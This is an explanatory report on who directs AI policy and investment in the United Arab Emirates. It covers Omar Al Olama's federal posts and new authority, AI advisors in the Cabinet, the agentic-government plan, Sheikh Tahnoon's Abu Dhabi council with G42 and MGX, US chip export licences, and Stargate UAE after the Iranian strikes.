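# Who leads AI for the United Arab Emirates: Omar Al Olama, Sheikh Tahnoon and the AI councils

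## The federal AI minister and his office, 2017 to 2026

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler and government. In October 2017 it became the first country to appoint a minister for artificial intelligence, Omar Sultan Al Olama, who still held the post in late 2026. Al Olama is part of the federal government. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, heads the largest state-backed AI companies and the council that makes AI policy for the emirate of Abu Dhabi. The minister's authority depends on how the federation divides power.

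### The federation and its companies

The rulers of the seven emirates form the Federal Supreme Council, the state's highest body, which elects the president. By custom, the president is the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate, and the prime minister is the ruler of Dubai. Inc. Arabia's *The UAE Aims To Become World's First Government* lists Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed as president and ruler of Abu Dhabi, and Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid as prime minister and ruler of Dubai. The prime minister chairs the Cabinet and announces its members, but not on his authority alone. He changed the government in June 2025 after consulting the president "and with his approval", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*.

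The constitution gives the federation matters such as defence and foreign affairs and leaves the rest to the emirates, including their oil and gas. Abu Dhabi has nearly all of the oil, so its government can pay for projects without going through the federal budget. Some of this money reaches technology through state-backed companies, which a government or a fund it controls owns or finances. Two of these are G42, which builds data centres and AI services, and MGX, which invests in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both. The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) handles AI policy and investment for Abu Dhabi, according to Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council*. It is also a body of the emirate and outside the federal minister's portfolio.

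### Al Olama's posts

In July 2020 the government added the digital economy and remote work to Al Olama's portfolio. In 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, he became director general of both the Prime Minister's Office, which is part of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, and the office of Dubai's crown prince. He is also a trustee and deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, a Dubai government body that promotes new technology, and chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy. None of these posts is in Abu Dhabi's government. They place him close to the prime minister and the crown prince, which may matter more in practice than his ministerial title.

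A minister of state in the UAE sits in the Cabinet but usually has no large department. It is unclear whether to call Al Olama's a ministry or an office. In April 2026 the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* described the 2020 change as the establishment of a ministry. Two months later the same press office listed an "Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications" among the bodies the government was about to merge.

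On 14 June 2026, the prime minister announced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which Al Olama chairs and which reports directly to the Cabinet. It took over the work of Al Olama's office, the telecoms regulator's digital government arm and the UAE Data Office. This merger is the largest formal addition to Al Olama's powers since 2017. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* lists the authority's functions, which include leading the national AI strategy, managing government data, running national data platforms, proposing laws, and setting data and AI standards that federal bodies must follow. The announcement did not include a founding law, a budget or a headcount.

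The list of functions also shows the limits of the job. The Authority proposes legislation, but others decide on it. It ensures compliance "across federal entities", but its role with the emirates is only to align federal and local projects. The list does not mention licensing or fining private companies. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) points out that the Data Office, one of the three bodies that Al Olama inherited, never became fully operational, and that the federal data protection law of 2021 still had no implementing regulations and no clearly designated supervisor for the private sector. The firm reports that the market expects the Authority to fill both gaps.

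Al Olama's earlier federal committee is harder to trace. The World Economic Forum lists a "UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain" among his initiatives to speed up the digital economy. It was not among the bodies merged in June 2026, and the federal council that now oversees AI has a different chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed. In April 2026 the prime minister renamed an existing committee of ministers the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, with Sheikh Mansour as chairman, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. Sheikh Mansour is a vice president, a deputy prime minister and another brother of the president. He was still chairing the council at the government's annual meetings in November, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية» يستعرض مستجدات تنفيذ المبادرات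 الحكومية* (2026). The council reviews policies and legislation from across the federal government, so it outranks the AI minister on most questions that would matter to him.

Al Olama represents the UAE abroad. In July 2026 he stood in for the president at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Al Bayan's *نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة.. عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي* (2026). At home, he is one of several senior figures involved in AI. When the president attended a session on national AI plans in November 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Abu Dhabi official, gave the opening remarks. *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers, officials* (2025), on the UAE President's website, lists Al Olama among the participants, with the education minister, several Abu Dhabi officials and the chief executives of MGX and G42.

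### The 2031 strategy and the people meant to carry it out

The UAE launched its national AI strategy, which runs to 2031, in the same year it appointed the minister. Al Olama has said the strategy predates his tenure. In a February 2026 lecture at the National Defence College (2026), he named its priority sectors as energy, cybersecurity, logistics, healthcare and education. Morgan Lewis puts the strategy's economic target at 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in additional growth. That target is difficult to check because nobody can observe the growth the country would have had without AI.

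According to Al Olama in Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy*, the government first sent senior officials to study at the University of Oxford and other institutions "because we wanted to eliminate ignorance". It then introduced chief AI officers, who are responsible for carrying out the strategy in their own ministry or agency. Al Olama said he needs them because "I can't oversee every department myself".

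Al Olama also said that every federal and local government entity now has a chief AI officer. The available evidence doesn't confirm this. "More than 20" chief AI officers met Dubai's crown prince in November 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025), which also mentions a study trip to the United States and a leadership course. A workshop the following year drew officials from 50 federal entities. Al Olama may well be right, since some officers may not have attended the meeting, but a published list of officers would settle the question. The government has also launched an AI Readiness Index to measure how well prepared federal bodies are. The president's website described what the index measures but gave no scores.

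Government purchasing gives Al Olama's programmes more power over private firms. Dubai runs an "AI Seal", which grades AI companies from D to S according to their presence in the country and their contribution to it. Al Olama told Frontier Enterprise that only companies with a seal can win government contracts, and that an agency with two similar pitches must choose an S-rated company over a C-rated one. To qualify, a company must show how its models work. Dubai created the seal without a federal AI law behind it.

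### An AI system with a seat at the Cabinet

In June 2025 the prime minister announced that, from January 2026, a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be an advisory member of the Cabinet, of the committee of ministers now under Sheikh Mansour, and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies. An advisory member analyses and recommends but has no vote. *AI advisors for all UAE government*, in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, reported that the decision followed a successful trial in Cabinet meetings.

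The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system as a current advisory member of all these boards, but gives no example of a board that consulted it or a decision that it changed. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System* credits a sister project, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, with speeding up legislation by as much as 70 percent. The Cabinet created the office in April 2025 to bring AI into the drafting of laws. But in January 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, told an audience in Davos that the government was still developing its AI system for legislation. She added that authority over decisions "must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). An unfinished system may already be useful, but a claimed gain of 70 percent needs more evidence than a newsletter's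 summary.

On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the launch of the next version, a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisors. They analyse the policies and laws that come before ministers, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare foreign practice and make recommendations, drawing on an approved set of sources. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* adds that the Cabinet also approved a system for *issuing* its decisions with the support of AI agents, "within a governed framework". The press office did not explain how far that support goes or who gives final approval. Given what Al Hammadi had promised in January, this seems to need explaining more than anything else the Cabinet approved that day.

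### Half the government on AI agents

On 23 April 2026, the prime minister announced the most ambitious plan, under which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, would run 50% of government sectors, services and operations within two years. The president ordered the plan, Sheikh Mansour oversees it, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. The announcement included no role for Al Olama, the minister for AI, whose 2023 post at the Prime Minister's Office is inside Al Gergawi's ministry. The new Authority has since brought Al Olama closer to the work, because its mandate includes a digital government that runs on agents.

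Much of what followed was preparation:

- On 18 May the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees. It also told each minister to head a team in his or her own ministry, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.
- Two days later Al Gergawi presented the framework to more than 400 senior officials at a retreat, as Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reported.
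- In June the Cabinet began a 90-day sprint in which every federal entity had to choose, design and start implementing an agent service of its own, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*.
- On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, through which federal bodies can obtain AI models and tools. Seventeen partner companies and institutions joined two days later.

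The best official evidence of progress is a review of the first phase by Sheikh Mansour's council in early September, about when the sprint was due to end. That phase had focused on building skills, surveying government services and tasks, and setting priorities. The projects that ministries had submitted would launch "in the coming phase", according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). A few agents may have been running already, since Middle East AI News had reported the launch of the first ones by mid-June. But five months into a 24-month plan, the government reported mainly groundwork. Mira, an AI assistant for government services, is due in March 2027. The training programme was still enlisting help in late November, when nine technology companies agreed to support it, according to Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology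 companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Al Olama has described a "control tower" for tracking the agents' decisions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

It will be hard to tell whether the government has reached 50%. The target covers sectors, services and operations, which differ greatly in size, and the announcements do not define how much of a service an agent must handle before the service counts. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) sets out the strategy's other goals, which include cutting the time for government operations by at least half and improving the "quality and accuracy" of government output by 90 per cent, but there is no baseline for either. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt agents, and teams headed by those ministers will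 set the targets and choose the indicators, so ministers have good reason to count generously.

### What the government has measured

The firmest figures cover ordinary digital services and do not measure the use of AI. In 2025 federal bodies handled more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 services, and 92 percent of customers were satisfied with the government's priority services. The Dubai Media Office published these figures with the Cabinet's decisions of September 2026. They suggest that AI agents would have a large and well-used system to connect to.

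The Cabinet said the UAE ranked first in the world in "the AI adoption index", but named neither the publisher nor the method. The method matters because an index might count the residents who have tried a chatbot, the companies that pay for AI software or the government offices that use it. A small, rich, well-connected country could lead on the first count while its ministries lagged on the third. In the same statement, the Cabinet said the UAE ranked sixth in a technology index and ninth in digital competitiveness, again without naming who compiled the rankings.

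## Sheikh Tahnoon, the Abu Dhabi council, G42 and MGX, 2018 to 2026

Al Olama and the federal councils deal mostly with government services and with rules for federal bodies. Abu Dhabi controls the big AI investments and data centres, mostly through bodies that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

### Sheikh Tahnoon's posts

Sheikh Tahnoon became the UAE's national security adviser, a federal post, in February 2016. On 9 March 2023 Abu Dhabi made him chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), its largest sovereign wealth fund, which invests the emirate's oil money. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Reshuffles Boards of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2023) described the appointment as "consolidating his power" and noted that he already headed the country's largest bank. Later that month the president named two of his brothers, Sheikh Tahnoon and Sheikh Hazza, deputy rulers of Abu Dhabi, according to the emirate's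 financial free zone, ADGM (2023).

He was still national security adviser and deputy ruler on 6 November 2026, when Aletihad reported his meeting with Jonathan Powell, his British counterpart. About two weeks earlier, he met an American venture capitalist to discuss working together, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026). He also kept his main company posts. He chaired G42's year-end board meeting in 2025, ADIA's first board meeting of 2026 and MGX's third in October. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) also lists him as chairman of International Holding Company, a conglomerate on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange.

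Sheikh Tahnoon has lost one large fund, ADQ, whose assets include Etihad Airways and the stock exchange. He chaired ADQ and led a board meeting as late as 19 December 2025, according to ADQ (2025). Six weeks later Abu Dhabi folded ADQ, with its $263 billion in assets, into L'imad, a new state fund chaired by the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the president's eldest son. Bloomberg Government's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* (2026) said Sheikh Khaled's heft had "ballooned in recent days". Sheikh Tahnoon kept ADIA, which manages about $1 trillion, far more than ADQ held.

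### The council's remit and members

The president, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, created the AIATC by law in January 2024. The law made it responsible for "developing and implementing policies and strategies" on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology in the emirate, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. The same body therefore sets policy and directs investment. The announcement mentions no power to license or fine companies.

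Later official texts describe a broader role for the council. In February 2025 the Abu Dhabi Media Office wrote that the council had been "regulating" policies as well as developing them. In October 2026 the state news agency, in a report carried by Al Bayan, called it Abu Dhabi's supreme authority for AI projects, investments and research. Neither text cites a new law, so it is unclear whether the council gained powers or the press offices only changed their wording.

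The president has changed the membership twice. On 12 February 2025 he enlarged the council from six members to nine; Akin Gump's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) gives the date. On 23 October he added Humaid Abushibs and Ahmed Al Kuttab, made Khaldoon Al Mubarak secretary general and kept everyone else. All eleven members attended the council's meeting a year later. Several of the positions below appear in The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, and others in a news report that Bumfrey (2026) reposted on a blog.

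| Member | Government post | Company or fund |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman | National security adviser; deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | Chairs G42, MGX, ADIA and International Holding Company |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, vice chairman | Crown prince; chairman of the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet | Chairs L'imad |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak, secretary general | Chairman of the Executive Affairs Authority | Runs Mubadala, a state fund; director of G42, MGX and L'imad |
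| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance | Runs L'imad; chairs the telecoms group e&; director of G42 and MGX |
| Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi | Federal investment minister | Ran ADQ until January 2026, then moved to Lunate, an investment manager |
| Sultan Al Jaber | Federal minister of industry and advanced technology | Runs ADNOC, the state oil company |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Adviser to the president; secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council | Chairs EDGE, a defence group |
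| Peng Xiao | None | Runs G42; director of MGX |
| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | Chairman of the President's Office for Strategic Affairs | None |
| Ahmed Al Kuttab | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement | None |
| Humaid Abushibs | Head of the UAE Accountability Authority, the federal auditor | None |

Eight of the eleven run or chair a company or a fund. Sheikh Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng already sat on the board of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, when the American private equity firm Silver Lake announced its investment in the company in 2021. Three years later, the same four men were among the council's six founding members.

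Even the government's Abu Dhabi Media Office makes little distinction between the council, G42 and MGX. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* lists MGX board meetings and a G42 research venture with Microsoft among the council's news.

### What happens at the meetings

At its June 2025 meeting, the council reviewed AI projects, investments and research in the emirate and discussed how to attract foreign AI companies and skilled people. It also heard updates on ADQ, e& and the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi Media Office reported. In October 2025 it heard updates on ADQ again, ADNOC, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Government Enablement. Members were in effect reviewing one another's work, since they ran or chaired all of these bodies except the Department of Government Enablement, whose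 chairman joined the council soon afterwards.

The October 2025 meeting also covered Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, under which the emirate aims to have the world's first "AI-enabled government" by 2027. Official descriptions of this goal vary widely. When the president reshuffled the council that month, the Abu Dhabi Media Office wrote of a "fully AI-native" government, and a year later the state news agency wrote of one that relies entirely on AI. A government could call itself AI-enabled after giving its staff a chatbot, while total reliance on AI would go well beyond the federal plan to run half of government on agents by 2028. None of the announcements includes a test for success or specifies whether "by 2027" means the start or end of that year.

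The council met again on 6 October 2026. It reviewed the joint UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, research, recruitment, open-source AI models (which anyone can download and adapt) and the government's progress towards the 2027 goal. Sheikh Tahnoon told members that Abu Dhabi aimed to help develop AI as well as adopt it, and that investment, research and foreign partnerships should build a scientific base in the emirate.

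The crown prince does much of the visible work on the 2027 goal. In September 2026 he led a meeting at which AI tools "shaped discussion" of public programmes, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). In November the emirate signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education after he met its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

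The announcements of all three council meetings describe what members reviewed, discussed and praised, but report no decisions, votes or sums of money. The council presumably makes decisions, given who sits on it, but the public learns of the results from companies and other government bodies.

### G42 and its owners

G42 started in 2018 under Royal Group, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon controls. Mubadala took a stake in 2020, and Silver Lake became the first American investor in 2021 with $800 million, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Microsoft invested in 2024, after G42 agreed to break with its Chinese suppliers. The newsletter adds that G42 rarely discloses the size of investments in its shares, so outsiders know the main shareholders but not their exact stakes.

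G42's American investors have seats on its board. Brad Smith of Microsoft, Egon Durban of Silver Lake and Martin Edelman, an American lawyer, took part in the 2025 year-end meeting, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. They are the people outside the Abu Dhabi government most likely to question management. But Microsoft and Silver Lake are minority shareholders, and both have other business with the emirate's funds.

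G42 sells computing power and the services that run on it. It bought Injazat, which supplied digital services to governments and companies, and Khazna, which builds and runs data centres. Core42 is its cloud business. G42 is also looking for work abroad. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece* that it signed initial agreements in Greece in October 2026 on AI infrastructure, government services, life sciences and smart cities, but agreements of this kind do not commit anyone to build anything.

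In February 2025 e& announced that it would sell its 40% stake in Khazna for $2.2 billion in a deal with G42, the majority shareholder. MGX and Silver Lake then emerged as minority owners, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, and Al Zaabi, who chairs e&, is a director of G42. These overlapping posts don't make the price unfair, and e& expected a gain of $1.4 billion before tax and a federal levy and planned to use the proceeds to pay down debt. But they do give e& shareholders a reason to ask whether the company bargained hard.

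Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has been on the council since its creation and appears to be the only member without a government post. He brings technical and commercial knowledge that few officials have. He also helps write policy for a market in which his company is the largest local supplier, and he takes part in MGX's board meetings, where directors decide which other AI companies to back.

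### MGX's fund and stakes

Mubadala and G42 founded MGX in 2024. It buys stakes in AI developers, chip businesses and data centres. In June 2026 it closed one of the largest funds raised solely for AI. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* put the total at $49 billion and reported that MGX was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets.

No published breakdown shows how much of the $49 billion came from outsiders. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, lists the sources as regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutional investors, and describes the fund as a break with Abu Dhabi's habit of investing its own oil wealth. But "regional sovereign wealth funds" could include Abu Dhabi's. The split matters for control because pension funds usually expect regular reports and some say over conflicts of interest,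 while a fund with only government money could operate without either.

MGX owns parts of three competing AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. This spreads its risk and gives Abu Dhabi a relationship with whichever company does best. Dina also describes a $30 billion data-centre venture with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, and talks about a multi-billion-dollar deal for DayOne, a data-centre company in Singapore. Unusually, MGX bought into the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to Donald Trump's family.

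The October 2026 board meeting gave a rare look at MGX's recent purchases. MGX had joined a $65 billion funding round for Anthropic, which valued the company at $965 billion, and a $5 billion round for the data company Databricks. Directors also discussed MGX's holding in SpaceX, which had taken over xAI earlier in the year and whose income from renting out computing power was growing fast. They reviewed revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing for possible stock market listings. Al Bayan, which carried the state news agency's account, reported that directors considered using some existing investments to return cash to early investors. The account gives the size of each funding round but not MGX's share, so the value of the stakes it bought cannot be calculated.

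These stakes also complicate Abu Dhabi's position as a customer. When the emirate signed its November agreements with OpenAI, it bought from a company that its own investment firm partly owns. The officials who choose the supplier and the investors who profit from the choice answer to the same small group. The agreements may still be the best available, since OpenAI is one of very few companies that could do the work.

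### Security, policy and investment in the same hands

Critics object mainly to Sheikh Tahnoon's combination of posts. Middle East Monitor's *UAE spymaster who wants to 'eliminate all threats' seeks an iron grip* (2026) makes the accusation in its title. They worry that a national security adviser, who has reasons to want access to data, also chairs a company that stores and processes a great deal of it.

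The best-known allegation concerns ToTok, a messaging app popular in the Gulf. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the UAE government was using it to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. The newspaper relied on American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment, which outsiders could not check. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The Associated Press then found that company records listed G42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder. Peng had earlier run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. Reuters reported that DarkMatter employed former American intelligence staff in a government hacking operation. ToTok's co-founder, Giacomo Ziani, denied that the app was a spying tool and told the Associated Press that he had not known of any ties between the people behind it and the intelligence services.

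The reporting does not establish what Sheikh Tahnoon knew about the app, and it is poor evidence of how G42 handles data seven years later, with Microsoft on its board. But it explains why foreign governments and customers want more than the company's assurances. In many countries they could turn to an independent regulator, but G42's chairman also chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council, and the federal data office never became fully operational before Al Olama's new authority absorbed it.

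The main argument for the arrangement is speed. A large data centre needs land, electricity, capital and, for American AI chips, an understanding with Washington. Peng can bring a proposal to a council that includes the heads of the finance department, the state oil company and several funds, and is chaired by the national security adviser. Analysts made a similar argument about the merger of ADQ into L'imad, which EnterpriseAM reported was about speed and tighter strategic control as regional competition grew. The argument is reasonable and fits the pace of MGX's investments, but it is hard to test because the council does not publish what it decides or when. Quick decisions are also not necessarily good ones, and few council members have a professional reason to object.

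Sheikh Tahnoon shares power with the president and the crown prince. The president appoints the council's members and can replace them. The crown prince, who is the council's vice chairman, attended all three meetings described above and took over ADQ. Sheikh Tahnoon may also be thinking about the next generation. Intelligence Online's *La fille du maître-espion d'Abu Dhabi, future princesse de l'IA* (2026) reported in July that he had quietly begun to position his daughter in Abu Dhabi's technology circles.

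## Stargate UAE and the supply of American AI chips, 2023 to 2026

Sheikh Tahnoon's companies depend on the United States for their AI chips. Nvidia and a few other American companies design the best ones, and since 2023 the UAE has needed the US government's permission to buy them in quantity. This gives the US Commerce Department a large influence over how fast Abu Dhabi can carry out its plans.

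### Export licences and the fear of China

An export licence is permission to send a controlled product to a particular foreign buyer. The exporter checks whether the product, the destination or the buyer's plans require a licence. If so, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults other departments and can refuse, approve, or approve with limits on quantity and use. The buyer may need further permission to pass the goods on.

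Export license decisions depend heavily on the review policy officials apply. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse a license unless the exporter persuades them otherwise, while case-by-case review has no default. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change does not cover Nvidia's newer, stronger chips.

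The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and officials then worried about ways around the ban. A middleman could buy chips legally in Abu Dhabi and ship them to China, or a Chinese company could rent computing time in an Emirati data centre, which is harder to police because no chips cross a border. G42 attracted particular suspicion because it had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. In remarks the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in February, a critic of the chip sales said American national security officials had called G42 a possible "conduit" for technology to China. Much of the underlying intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had evidence that chips or designs had leaked or only thought they might.

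### From restrictions to a bargain, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its chip licence requirement to dozens of countries through which Chinese buyers might obtain chips. The UAE was included because it belonged to Country Group D:4, the BIS list of countries that raise missile technology concerns.

G42 responded by choosing the American side. Peng Xiao said late that year that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment arm then sold its holdings in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the companies signed a security agreement worked out with both governments. The US government now had an American company inside G42 that itself depended on export licences and had a lot to lose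 from a breach. But Microsoft is not a neutral inspector, because it also earns more when G42 grows.

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy freely, and China remained shut out. Most other countries, including the UAE, faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, with higher limits for companies and governments that met security conditions. The caps never took effect because the Trump administration announced their withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

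That same week, on 15 May, Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a 5-gigawatt AI campus and a new technology partnership, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

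One proposal under discussion would have sent the UAE 500,000 chips, a fifth of them for G42, according to a New York Times report summarised in BeInCrypto's *Senator Warren Comments on Trump's Crypto and AI Backroom Deals*. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, argued that supplying allies would strengthen America's lead in technology. His case rests on the idea that a country that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones and build on Chinese software.

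The actual licences came slowly and in smaller numbers. Microsoft said it received licences in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips to its own UAE data centres. The A100 is an old model used here as a unit of measurement, so the true number of chips is much lower. G42 had to wait until November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised the export of "up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). It is unclear whether each company could buy 35,000 or the two had to share that number.

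### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. It is named after Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The 2025 plan put the 5-gigawatt campus on one 10-square-mile site, with nuclear, solar and gas power. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

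G42 owns the project but cannot freely choose who uses its capacity. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The UAE promised strict measures to stop anyone diverting the technology, and the two governments agreed to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which require a provider to establish who is renting its computers. These checks are needed because physical security at the site does not control customers who log in from abroad.

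Emirati organisations can still benefit as customers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished data centre could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced AI models.

How many chips could 1 gigawatt run? Each chip needs power for its share of the servers, networking and cooling as well as for itself. Humain's plans give a rough total. Hancock reports that it intends to install around 27,000 Nvidia processors and develop up to 84 megawatts of capacity:

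- 84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 chips = about 3.1 kilowatts per chip
- 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 3.1 kilowatts = about 320,000 chips

This estimate is probably low, because 84 megawatts is a maximum and the two Humain figures may not cover the same phase. At 2 kilowatts per chip, it would be 500,000 chips. At the Humain ratio, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would need about 64,000 chips. The November 2025 licence would cover a little over half of those, even if G42 received all 35,000.

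Those 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus, were due to come online in 2026. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the two buildings for them were complete. G42 has not made clear how many chips it has installed or switched on.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. On 3 March, Amazon Web Services confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged another Amazon facility. This was probably the first attack on a hyperscaler's data centre with military weapons, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Iran's Revolutionary Guards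 claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the American military.

The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that in September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in one of its three UAE zones. A zone is a group of data centres that AWS designs to keep working if neighbouring zones fail. Most customers had already restored their work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said both of its UAE data centres were destroyed on the first day of the war. Salesforce ran them through Amazon, so they may well be the same facilities that AWS reported.

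Stargate UAE was an obvious next target. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the data center's supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

By September officials were rethinking the campus. Four of Reuters' sources expected it to become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would stay where it was, with added protection. Officials were considering air defences, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north and north-east. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the details under review. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "as planned" refers only to the first phase.

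On 15 September Al Olama told a Salesforce conference in San Francisco that the UAE would change its requirements for data centres and stop promoting their locations. "Unfortunately they're more important than bridges," he said (Stan, 2026, *UAE minister*). Secrecy could protect smaller, still unannounced sites. It can do little for Stargate UAE, because Iran has already put it on a map and commercial satellites can photograph it. Al Olama also does not control that project.

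### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, soon after the war, the Commerce Department lifted the chip licence requirement for a list of buyers in the UAE (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

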